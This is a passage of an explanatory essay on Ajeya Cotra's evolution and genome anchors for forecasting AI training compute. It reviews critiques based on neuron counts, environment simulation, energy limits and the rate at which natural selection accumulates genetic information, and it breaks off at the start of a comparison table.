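Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex organisms. She took the date from TimeTree, an online database of when groups of species diverged. She rounded loosely, since 600 million years is closer to 2×10^16 seconds than to the figure she used. In the same passage she also calls the period a billion years, which is 3×10^16 seconds. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

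For the number of animals, Cotra used a blog post on wild animal populations, which estimated that there are between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Taking the middle figure of 10^21 and assuming 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, she got 10^25 FLOP/s for nematodes alone. She compared this with the total for humans, which is slightly lower at about 7×10^24 FLOP/s (seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each).

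Humans were far rarer for most of their history than they are today, while Cotra thought the population of tiny animals had probably stayed about the same. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, fewer than 10^7 people were alive before farming. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would have contributed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what nematodes did. Cotra therefore treated the average animal in the history of nervous systems as something like a nematode.

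| Input | Cotra's value | Basis | Rough uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds | Date at which animals diverged from other organisms | A factor of two or three |
| Animals alive at once | 10^21 | Present-day nematodes, 10^20 to 10^22 | Tenfold either way, and more for the distant past |
| Computation per animal | 10^4 FLOP/s | About 7,500 synapses in one well-studied worm | Several orders of magnitude |

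The population figure is least reliable for the earliest period. Many nematodes live in soil, and there was little soil before plants spread over the land, so there may have been far fewer nematodes in the first hundred million years. That would lower the total only slightly, because the figures for later periods would not change.

Cotra refers to these animals as "our ancestors", but most of them were not. A nematode alive 300 million years ago, for example, belonged to a separate branch of the family tree. Counting only the populations on the line that led to humans would give a much smaller total. Counting every animal is more cautious for an upper bound, because nobody rerunning evolution could know in advance which line to follow, and the other branches supplied the food, parasites and competitors that shaped the human one.

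Cotra also acknowledged that her count leaves some things out. Cells had signalling systems before true neurons evolved, and for an animal with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She believed that engineers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations, which would have justified lowering the requirement. She left it at 10^41 partly to make up for the omissions, and called this "an easy fudge". She had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of her others.

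In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, Kurian objects to estimates that count only neurons, because they exclude every organism without them. He proposes a total for all eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), based partly on the optical behaviour of protein fibres inside cells. He counts elementary logical operations, which are hard to convert into FLOP. A forecaster would also need evidence that this activity helped produce intelligence before including it in the estimate.

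To turn her count into a forecast, Cotra multiplied it by a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, skewed towards lower values. That spread mostly reflects uncertainty about how much of evolution's computation engineers would need to repeat. The count itself has a separate error, which depends mainly on the method for converting biological measurements of a nervous system into FLOP/s.

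### Converting synapses into FLOP/s

The best-studied nematode, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions across which neurons pass signals to one another. Cotra cites this number in support of her estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s, which works out to slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

For the human brain she relied on a 2020 report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One way to make the conversion starts from two biological measurements that Cotra quotes from it:

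1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each synapse receives a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2×10^15 signals a second in the whole brain.
3. A computer needs some number of operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. At one operation per signal, the brain performs 10^13 to 2×10^15 FLOP/s. At 100 operations, it performs 10^15 to 2×10^17.

Cotra's central figure is 10^15 FLOP/s. Biologists can improve the first two steps by measurement, but the third depends on how much of what happens at a synapse affects behaviour. In an artificial neural network, a connection multiplies its input by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. A real synapse's effect varies with the timing of the signal, the synapse's position on the cell and its recent activity. If the brain uses all of these, an estimate of a few operations per signal will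 be too low.

Step 3 may also overestimate the computation needed. Moravec extrapolated from the retina to estimate that doing the work of a whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second, assuming that an efficient program could do the job of a thousand neurons without simulating any of them. A pocket calculator adds numbers with far less computation than a simulation of a person doing so would need, and programs may be able to do some of the brain's other work with similar savings.

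Both possibilities remain open, so the published range is very wide. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the estimates in Carlsmith's review go from 10^12 to 7×10^21 FLOP/s, nearly ten orders of magnitude. If the figure for a nematode scaled in proportion, Cotra's total could range from 10^38 to 7×10^47 FLOP. The extremes deserve less weight than the middle, but no other input in her calculation could change the total as much.

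The worm may need a different conversion from the one used for the human brain. Most neurons in *C. elegans* signal by gradually raising or lowering their voltage, rather than by firing all-or-nothing pulses as human neurons do. Counting pulses therefore doesn't work for these cells, and the figure of one operation per synapse per second is little more than a convenient assumption, even though the worm accounts for most of the total.

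Ahuja and Schmidt also object to the unit. They call the conversion "very weird" because evolution and brains do not work in floating-point operations. The 10^15 FLOP/s assigned to a brain is the speed of a computer that could do the same job. Even Cotra's count of what animals did is therefore partly a judgement about how much computation a machine would need to do it.

### Shulman and Bostrom's hardware estimate

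Shulman and Bostrom published an estimate of how much computation a simulation of evolution would take eight years before Cotra did. They imagined engineers running a genetic algorithm on the scale of natural selection. The test that scores each candidate usually takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm. To score a brain, the program would probably have to simulate its growth, learning and thinking. They therefore counted neurons rather than organisms, because the computer would spend its time simulating neurons.

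Counting organisms would give a very different result. The world contains 4×10^30 to 6×10^30 bacteria and other cells without nuclei, compared with about 10^19 insects. Shulman and Bostrom quote a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. That is at least twelve orders of magnitude more than Moravec's figure of at most 10^18 survival experiments. Most of the creatures in Baum's estimate had no nervous system, and engineers can ignore much of what their evolution achieved. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that supplies a cell with energy.

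Baum thought that some of the evolution before the first neurons mattered for AI, because it had already organised genomes in a way that made later search more effective. If he was right, a count that starts with the first neurons leaves out relevant computation.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the total number of neurons by assuming that all 10^19 insects have 10^5 neurons each, as a fruit fly does, which gives 10^24. They knew this was generous, since many small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiplied by ten to allow for birds, mammals, reptiles and tiny marine crustaceans, which gave 10^25.

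The cost of simulating each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron, in real time |
|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | About 10^9 to 10^10 |

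The paper's simulation would cover a billion years of evolution in one year, so it would have to run a billion times faster than real time. The required computing speed is therefore 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. With the per-neuron figures in the table, this comes to between 10^34 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44, and its low end is a thousand times smaller than the stated inputs imply. Bostrom repeated the paper's range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

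The slip affects their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer hardware, would not be enough. They wrote that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. Starting from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s, that pace reaches the printed figure of 10^31 in almost exactly a century and the corrected figure of 10^34 in about 120 years, so the correction strengthens their conclusion.

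These figures are rates, so comparing them with Cotra's total requires multiplying them by the 3×10^7 seconds in a year. This gives between 3×10^41 and 3×10^51 FLOP, which puts Cotra's 10^41 just below the bottom of the range. A reader who mistook the rates for totals would put her figure near the top. The one-year deadline changes the hardware speed required but not the total, since machines a tenth as fast would perform the same number of operations in ten years.

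Both of Cotra's main inputs contribute to her lower total. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 worms have about 3×10^23 neurons, about a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. She also assumed only about 33 FLOP/s per worm neuron, which is close to the figure for the least computationally demanding kind of simulation in the table.

Cotra compared nematodes with humans but did not estimate the computation performed by animals in between, such as insects. If each of the 10^24 insect neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate performs 33 FLOP/s, insects perform about three times as much computation as her nematodes. At about 10^4 FLOP/s, the rate her figures imply for human neurons, insects would perform a thousand times as much. The true ratio is probably lower, because Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overcounted the neurons and because insects have not existed for the whole period. Still,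 nematodes may not be typical of the animals that did the computation, and for this reason alone her estimate of 10^41 FLOP could be too low by an order of magnitude or two.

### Bodies and environments

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a review of Cotra's report in which Jennifer Lin argued that a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment for the simulated brains to respond to, and simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect each brain to it. She did not expect this to delay AI development, given how good virtual worlds had become, but thought it might account for a significant part of the computation. She did not estimate how much.

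Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, made the same objection with an example from games. A program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the model that chooses the moves, though tracking the board takes almost no computation. Sempere could not say how detailed the simulated world would have to be for evolution, so he gave two reference points. A computer suitable for the building game Minecraft runs at about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. A planned £1.2 billion weather computer, which would simulate only the atmosphere, would run at 6×10^16 FLOP/s.

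Both of these figures are speeds. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals by assuming that the hardware ran for 10^16 seconds. This gave 5×10^27 FLOP for Minecraft. For the atmosphere, they used an older machine, Japan's Earth Simulator, which had a peak speed of 4.1×10^13 FLOP/s, and got 4×10^29 FLOP. As they noted, this overstates the computation needed, because a simulation can run faster than real time. The Earth Simulator needed about 4×10^16 FLOP to simulate one day of weather. At that rate, a billion years would take only about 1.5×10^28 FLOP.

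All of these totals are negligible compared with Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. Even Sempere's newer weather computer would reach only 6×10^32 FLOP in the same time, less than a hundred-millionth of that figure. But neither the weather model nor Minecraft could support the evolution in question. The weather model divides the air into boxes kilometres across, which contain no food or predators. One computer can run a Minecraft world for a handful of players, but the simulation would need to hold 10^21 worms.

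The computation needed to simulate the environment depends on how a programmer would distribute the detail. Suppose the environment gets as much computation as the neurons, 10^25 FLOP/s. Earth's surface measures 5×10^14 square metres, so this is enough for one computer that can run Minecraft on every 25 square metres, oceans included. That seems generous, and it would only double Cotra's total. If each nematode needed its own such computer, the environment would need 5×10^48 FLOP, about 50 million times as much as the neurons.

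Cotra expected environments to take much less computation to run than the models that learn in them. This is a reasonable assumption for training on text, where the environment is a stored file. It is harder to defend for simulated evolution. Most of the animals have tiny brains but still have bodies that push through soil, digest and reproduce, so everything other than the brain takes a larger share of the computation than it would for animals with bigger brains.

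Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They considered simulating only what the sharpest-eyed human ancestor could perceive, but this would leave out microbes, which affected human evolution even though no ancestor could see them. They also considered a smaller planet, but it would have fewer animals and therefore fewer mutations. More fundamentally, they recognised that once a forecaster chooses which parts of the world to keep, the estimate becomes a guess about what a more efficient version of evolution might need, rather than a description of what evolution did.

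One blogger whose work Ahuja and Schmidt review avoided these choices by including everything. He reasoned that natural selection changes DNA, and that neurons influence it only through their effect on survival, as hearts and stomachs do. He concluded that a true upper bound requires simulating molecules. He assumed 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, which makes 10^44 atoms. At one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. The post gave 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt corrected as a probable typo.

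The inputs do not support a real estimate of the computation needed for an atom-level simulation. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of 10^6 is unexplained and that one FLOP per atom is far too little, since every atom affects its neighbours. Programs that simulate molecules usually recalculate the forces about 10^15 times per simulated second, which would raise the total to at least 10^75. The atmosphere alone contains about twice as many atoms as the blogger included. His argument about DNA is stronger than his arithmetic. It shows that there is no special reason to treat a count of neurons as the computation done by natural selection, but it does not show that a useful simulation would need to follow every molecule.

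Another difficulty, which Lin raised, is that a programmer has to specify in advance which designs a search may try, whereas natural selection could alter almost anything about a nervous system, including its types of cell and how they connected. If none of the programmer's designs were as capable as a human brain, the search would fail however much computation it used. Lin suggested getting an upper bound by defining a set of designs that includes the human brain and estimating the computation needed to search all of it. But nobody knows how to define such a set. Brains send signals backwards as well as forwards and rewire themselves throughout life, and the artificial networks of 2020 did little of either.

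### Estimates from energy

Computation uses energy, so the energy available to life limits how much computation evolution can have done. Ege Erdil proposed estimating this limit in a forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The method doesn't require counting animals or choosing a world to simulate.

He used Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the heat that a computer must give off. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

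E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4×10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Earth absorbs about 4×10^24 joules of sunlight a year and eventually radiates it back to space. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, the limit is 3×10^−23 joules per bit, so a year's sunlight would pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four deductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt set out:

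| Correction | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|
| Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |
| A FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the sunlight does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |

Together they lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

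Only the temperature correction follows directly from physics. With that correction alone, ordinary computing processes on Earth could have erased at most about 10^54 bits in a billion years. This limit is secure but much too high to be useful. The other corrections lower it to a more useful 10^45, but they depend on estimates of how inefficient life is, so this figure is a cautious estimate rather than a strict bound.

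A commenter on the post disputed the comparison between brains and the Landauer limit. He pointed out that a floating-point operation consists of many elementary steps, and that real computers and brains lose most of their energy in the wiring between components. Erdil agreed that his bound was very loose. He replied that a loose bound is easier to justify for a physical process that nobody understands well, and that he had already allowed about five orders of magnitude for this inefficiency.

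Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the estimate by replacing the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human being. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a person uses per FLOP. One version counts only the energy the brain uses, about 20 watts, while the other counts all the energy the person gets from food, about 100 watts. They assumed that a joule used by a person produces more computation than the average joule of sunlight, since much of the sunlight only warms the air or reflects off clouds.

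| Method | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6×10^35 | 6×10^41 | 6×10^46 |
| Energy used by the whole body | 2×10^35 | 2×10^37 | 2×10^40 |
| Energy used by the brain | 2×10^36 | 9×10^37 | 6×10^40 |

Their best guesses are about 1,000 to 6,000 times lower than Cotra's 10^41. The figures they recommend, 2×10^40 and 6×10^40, are upper bounds and only a little below hers, so they understate the revision.

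These results deserve caution. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. If all the sunlight Earth absorbs powered computation at that efficiency, the total over a billion years would be about 2×10^47 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above their upper bound. Most of the reduction must therefore come from other assumptions about the energy, not from the brain's efficiency. Both methods also need a figure for the brain's FLOP/s, so the dispute over synapses affects these energy estimates too. Ahuja and Schmidt published their summary in 2024 as a draft and warned that they might not have fully checked its facts.

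The brain's energy efficiency provides a check on Cotra's estimate. At 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, her 10^25 FLOP/s would take 200 billion watts. Photosynthesis captures roughly 10^14 watts, about 500 times as much, and nearly all animals live on that energy directly or indirectly. So her estimate is well within what life could have powered. If every joule from photosynthesis had gone into brains as efficient as a human's, the total over a billion years would be about 10^44 FLOP. Animals could not have done much more computation than that unless their brains computed far more per joule than Cotra assumed.

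### Comparing the estimates

Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed simulation would take 3×10^51 FLOP, tens of millions of times more than this ceiling. The two figures are consistent because calculating the voltage in every part of every neuron takes far more arithmetic than reproducing the neuron's contribution to behaviour. For the same reason, a limit on the energy evolution used does not limit the computation needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt make this point about Erdil's approach, arguing that imitating a physical process may take more energy than the process used.

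The kind of figure a forecaster needs depends on the argument. Cotra's hypothesis is that AI training will be about as efficient as natural selection, so a count of nervous activity is a reasonable basis for comparison. Estimates of a language model's training compute leave out the effort of writing the internet, so it would be inconsistent to include the environment in evolution's total. According to Sempere, Misha Yagudin found it unclear whether Cotra meant a simulation of evolution at all.

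Karnofsky's upper-bound argument does require a simulation, because engineers who found no better method than natural selection would have to build the world as well as the brains. Yagudin suggested that an environment adding 10 percent to the computation would be within the model's precision. One that needed as much computation as the neurons would be concerning, ten times as much would mean the estimate was mistaken, and 10^10 times as much would be a disaster. On this scale, putting a Minecraft computer on every 25 square metres is already concerning, and giving every worm a detailed world of its own comes much closer to the disaster. Sempere recommended changing one's view by only 0.1 to 10 percent, depending on how much weight one had put on the evolutionary argument.

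The table converts every estimate to a total in FLOP.

| Quantity counted | Estimate by | Total FLOP | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems of all animals | Cotra | 10^41 | What evolution did |
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of the human body | Ahuja and Schmidt | At most 2×10^40; best guess 2×10^37 | What evolution did |
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of the human brain | Ahuja and Schmidt | At most 6×10^40; best guess 9×10^37 | What evolution did |
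| Sunlight, at the Landauer limit with deductions | Erdil | 10^45 | The most evolution could have done |
| 10^25 simulated neurons | Shulman and Bostrom, with the low end corrected | 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 | Cost of simulating brains |
| One Minecraft world or one atmosphere, without any animals | Sempere, converted by Ahuja and Schmidt | 5×10^27 to 4×10^29 | Cost of simulating an environment |
| Every atom in living things and part of their surroundings | A blogger, corrected by Ahuja and Schmidt | 10^60 | Cost of simulating everything |

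## Using the information in the genome instead

Nearly all the computation in Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP took place in worms and other small animals. What those animals learned disappeared when they died, and only their genes were passed on. A forecaster can therefore measure what evolution produced instead of the computation evolution used. For humans, the product is a genome small enough to fit on a memory stick.

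A human mind comes from two learning processes: natural selection over many generations and the brain's learning within one lifetime. For example, babies in Osaka and Oslo inherit much the same ability to learn a language but grow up speaking different languages.

The genome is too small to store what an adult knows, so it can only contain instructions for growing a brain that learns. It holds about 6×10^9 bits, while an adult brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or more than 10,000 synapses for every bit.

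### Learning within one lifetime

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a brain does after birth. Cotra multiplied her estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, by 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), roughly the time a person takes to get from infancy to peak productivity. The product is 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation to train and was not transformative, so the raw figure was too low for the methods of 2023.

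Cotra had already moved it up by about three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP. One reason was that AI models need far more experience than people do. Reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. She also cited a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an adviser on her report, in which human technologies tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

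Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, solid objects and the structure of language. These came from natural selection, and the lifetime anchor doesn't count the computation needed to find them.

Cotra's main doubt about the anchor was that it implied a company could probably have trained a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. She excluded the amounts of computation that developers had already tried, which raised her median to 10^28 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. Companies have since spent sums in that range on training and built large businesses on the results, so the lack of such spending in 2020 was weaker evidence against the anchor than it seemed.

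### The genome as a number of parameters

To get from the genome's size to a training requirement, Cotra used the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, meaning how much experience the learner needs before it gets one useful item of feedback.
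- P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of items of feedback, or data points, that a model of that size needs. Cotra estimated the constants K and α from theory and from trends in existing models.

The calculation then runs as follows:

1. DNA has four letters, so each of the genome's 3×10^9 base pairs holds two bits. That makes 6×10^9 bits, or 7.5×10^8 bytes. At one parameter per byte, P is 7.5×10^8.
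2. F is 10^16, ten times Cotra's figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient.
3. H is between one and 32 subjective years. The average is about five years, or 1.6×10^8 seconds.
4. With her values for K and α, the median requirement is about 3×10^33 FLOP.

Each data point requires F × H, or about 1.6×10^24 FLOP. That is close to the unadjusted lifetime anchor, because each data point is something like a short life. Dividing the total by this figure gives 1.9×10^9 data points, or roughly two for every parameter. The division is approximate because Cotra's figures are medians of wide distributions. In effect, the genome anchor puts one learning process inside the other. The model is trained over about two billion lifetimes of five years each, and after each one the training program adjusts the compact set of instructions the model started from.

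The result is about 30 million times smaller than the evolution anchor and about 30,000 times smaller than Cotra's median of 10^38 FLOP for an ordinary neural network that learns from similarly slow feedback. She expected such a network to need about 3×10^14 parameters, 400,000 times the number of bytes in the genome. The genome anchor is lower because it assumes that engineers can search among compact instructions for building a brain, as natural selection did, rather than among all possible large brains.

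### How long the feedback takes

The effective horizon length measures how much data a training program needs to tell whether a slight change to one of a model's parameters helped. One word may be enough if the model's job is to predict the next word, but if its job is to run a company, the evidence may take years to collect. In natural selection, the effect of a genetic change shows only after an animal has grown up and reproduced, which is why Cotra paired the genome anchor with a horizon of years. Evaluators of AI also measure a "time horizon", but that is the length of task a finished model can complete.

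Most abilities mix fast and slow feedback. Cotra gives the example of a simulated body that earns a reward if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning how to move at all is complicated, but the feedback comes at once. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but there is very little to learn. If the learner needs N data points for the first skill and M for the second, the effective horizon is

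(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With 10,000 data points on movement for each one on direction, this comes to about two steps. OpenAI's program for the game Dota seems to have benefited from something similar. According to Cotra, it learned to beat people at a 20-minute game with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

The average depends heavily on how much of the slow material is left to learn. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data goes to skills with one-second feedback, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with feedback ten times slower, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

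Cotra was more uncertain about the horizon length than about anything else in the formula. For ordinary neural networks of the same size and speed, her median requirement was 10^31 FLOP with a typical horizon of 32 seconds, 3×10^34 FLOP with one of nearly nine hours, and 10^38 FLOP with one of a year.

The evidence since 2020 favours the shorter horizons. Developers have trained language models mostly to predict the next word, with later rounds of practice on longer tasks, and these models now complete work that takes skilled people hours. This fits one of three views Cotra described as plausible, that prediction teaches general concepts and a model needs little extra training to apply them over longer periods. If that view is right, both the genome anchor and the long-horizon neural network estimate assume far too much experience per data point. However, these tasks take people hours rather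 than years, and some of the most important abilities may still depend on slow feedback.

### Cotra's doubts and the mouse calculation

Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10 percent. Taken literally, the anchor requires a model that performs about 13 million operations per subjective second for each of its parameters, whereas she estimated between 0.1 and 1,000 for ordinary networks. To build such a model, researchers would have to work out how the genome codes for a brain, or invent something equally good without understanding the biology. Cotra reasoned that if this were easy, they would have done it already, because it would have saved them a lot of computation.

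She found another reading more plausible, in which researchers train an ordinary large network, mostly on fast feedback, and use the genome only to estimate how many slow data points it needs. On this reading, the genome is small because little has to come from whole lives of trial and error, and everything else a person knows can be learned quickly.

Her test of both readings used mice. Mouse and human genomes are almost the same length, so the genome anchor gives a mouse 7.5×10^8 parameters too. Cotra assumed that a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain, running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, could learn new video games as well as a person. With one hour-long data point per parameter, training it takes

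10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5×10^8 = 2.7×10^23 FLOP

which she priced at $2.25 million in 2020. An ordinary network of that size would have cost about $200 million to train on the same problem. AI companies could easily afford the smaller sum, yet no model could learn a complicated new game in a few minutes. Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

By October 2026 the best models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, although their scores vary a great deal with the software that manages their memory. This largely removes the failure that Cotra pointed to, but it adds little support for the genome anchor. GPT-4 took nearly 80 times the mouse budget of 2.7×10^23 FLOP to train and was poor at such games, and the models that succeed took still larger efforts to train. Nobody has found a way to get this ability within the mouse budget. The comparison is imperfect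 because these models also learned law, chemistry and several dozen languages, which a model with only a mouse's abilities would not need.

The mouse version is in one respect a fairer test than the human one, because researchers could try it without an unusual design. It needs only about 130 operations per parameter per subjective second, which is well within the ordinary range. It would also need 750 million hours of varied games, or about 86,000 years of play. Success at that scale would be much better evidence for the genome anchor than anything the large models have done.

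### How much information selection can accumulate

The genome can store 750 megabytes, but selection may have filled only part of that capacity, since DNA that can mutate freely without affecting the animal carries no useful instructions. Biologists' estimates of how fast selection can add information differ by factors of thousands.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely a result would be without selection. Suppose one individual in 1,000 carries a new gene variant. If the variant has no effect, its chance of eventually spreading to the whole population is one in 1,000. If selection makes it spread, the gain is log2(1,000), or about ten bits.

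Selection achieves this through deaths and missing offspring, and the resulting loss of fitness is the substitutional load, L_e. Kimura's rate of gain is proportional to it:

H = L_e / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L_e bits per generation

(H here is a rate, not Cotra's horizon.) In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), Kimura had put the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation and about 10^8 bits over the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. He didn't measure the load directly, but derived it from the hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and other genetic properties to minimize the total loss of fitness.

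A total of 10^8 bits is 12.5 megabytes, a sixtieth of the genome's capacity. If a forecaster used that number of bytes as the parameter count and the number of data points fell in proportion, the genome anchor would drop to about 5×10^31 FLOP.

Other writers reached similarly low limits by counting survivors. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which amounts to three bits of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* put the limit for a mammal's gene pool at one bit per generation. He later added that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match his result.

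The physicist David MacKay had already explained why a population gains information faster with sex. In his model, each bit of the genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right bits. Without sex, offspring differ from their parent only by mutation, which is mostly harmful, and the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, children inherit different mixtures of their parents' right bits. In a genome of G bits, the number of right bits varies among children by something like √G, so removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. The human genome has about 6×10^9 bits, which gives a gain of about 77,000 bits per generation.

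That figure is too high for any real animal. In the model, each correct bit helps equally regardless of the others, but a variant useful in one genome can be harmful in another. The comparison between sexual and asexual populations has held up better, and *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits MacKay with showing that recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, speeds up the gain.

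Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information as the difference between the outcomes that selection makes likely and those that would be likely without it. If selection fixes n letters of DNA exactly, that is 2n bits, but it can also nudge thousands of sites slightly and store a fraction of a bit at each. The gain per generation is at most

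k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies among individuals, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents. Their worked example uses an effective population of 10^4 and a modest C of 0.03:

2 × 10^4 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

In a million generations this comes to 6×10^8 bits, or a tenth of the human genome's capacity.

| Calculation | Bits per generation | Generations to gain 6×10^8 bits |
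|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 2 billion |
| MacKay's model without sex | About 1 at most | 600 million |
| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 at most | 1 million |
| MacKay's model with sex | About 77,000 | 8,000 |

The older limits were much tighter because they assumed strong selection. In the extreme case, only carriers of a new variant reproduce, and the whole population has it one generation later. Hledík and colleagues show that this yields one bit per unit of C, while very weak selection can yield up to N bits. Most of the selection in the strong case only makes the variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. In one of their simulations, 1,000 sites held only 0.088 bits each but 88 bits together, with very little variation in fitness.

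They doubt that human ancestors ever gained 600 bits of information per generation for a million generations. Some selection was probably strong, but changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

Mutation also erases information, and early work suggested that selection could maintain only about 1/μ useful sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. For humans μ is about 10^−8, which allows 10^8 sites, or 25 megabytes. With recombination and weak selection, the theoretical limit rises to about N/μ bits per unit of C. At a C of 0.03, the limit is 3×10^10 bits, five times what the genome can hold, so mutation does not necessarily limit how much information the genome contains.

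This leaves a plausible range from Kimura's 10^8 bits to the full 6×10^9. The choice within this range changes the genome anchor by less than two orders of magnitude, much less than the choice of horizon does.

### From genome size to model size

Genome length is a poor measure of what an animal can do. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, and an onion has several times more. Less than 15 percent of the human genome is under detectable selection, according to a study that Hledík and colleagues cite, although weakly selected regions could add to the total. Many of the useful instructions concern livers, bones and immune systems. If a tenth of the genome bears on the brain, the parameter count falls to 7.5×10^7 and the training requirement also falls about tenfold. Cotra noted that a careful version of the anchor would need such a correction, but she kept the full genome as her central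 figure and allowed three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

The cell is a reason to raise the estimate. DNA does nothing until a working cell reads it, and every animal starts with an egg that already contains the machinery to do so. A programmer can sort a list with one short command because the programming language already includes a sorting routine. Similarly, a gene can be short because the cell and the laws of chemistry turn its sequence into a folded protein that moves, binds and sends signals. The genome's byte count includes the code for most of the cell's machinery, but not the chemistry that makes the code so compact. Engineers can use programming languages and existing network designs, but it is unknown whether these are as good for specifying a brain. If they are worse, the artificial genome will have to be longer.

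Even a short set of instructions can be very hard to find. A 20-character password takes only 20 bytes, but nobody can find it by gradually improving a guess, because a guess with 19 correct characters works no better than a random one. Gradient descent needs small changes to have small, measurable effects. Cotra warned that gradient descent might not work on a genome-like model, where one parameter influences millions of operations, and that researchers might have to train it without gradients. They would then need many more data points than her formula predicts.

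Animal genomes must allow gradual improvement, or selection could not have worked. But the genome anchor assumes that engineers can find an equivalent of the human genome with one 30-millionth of the computation in the evolution anchor. Whether they can depends on how much better gradient descent is than random mutation, and we can't infer that from the size of the genome.

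## Checking whether AI development works like natural selection

Comparing gradient descent with random mutation assumes that training a model is the part of AI development that corresponds to natural selection. But natural selection could instead correspond to researchers changing model designs from year to year, or to users adopting some finished models and ignoring others. These three processes run at very different speeds, so a number that is right for one can be wrong by many orders of magnitude for another.

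### Variation, inheritance and reproduction

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. None depends on DNA, so they can apply to software. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use these conditions to ask how closely AI development resembles evolution.

| Condition | Parameter updates in one training run | Design changes between models | Spread of models among users |
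|---|---|---|---|
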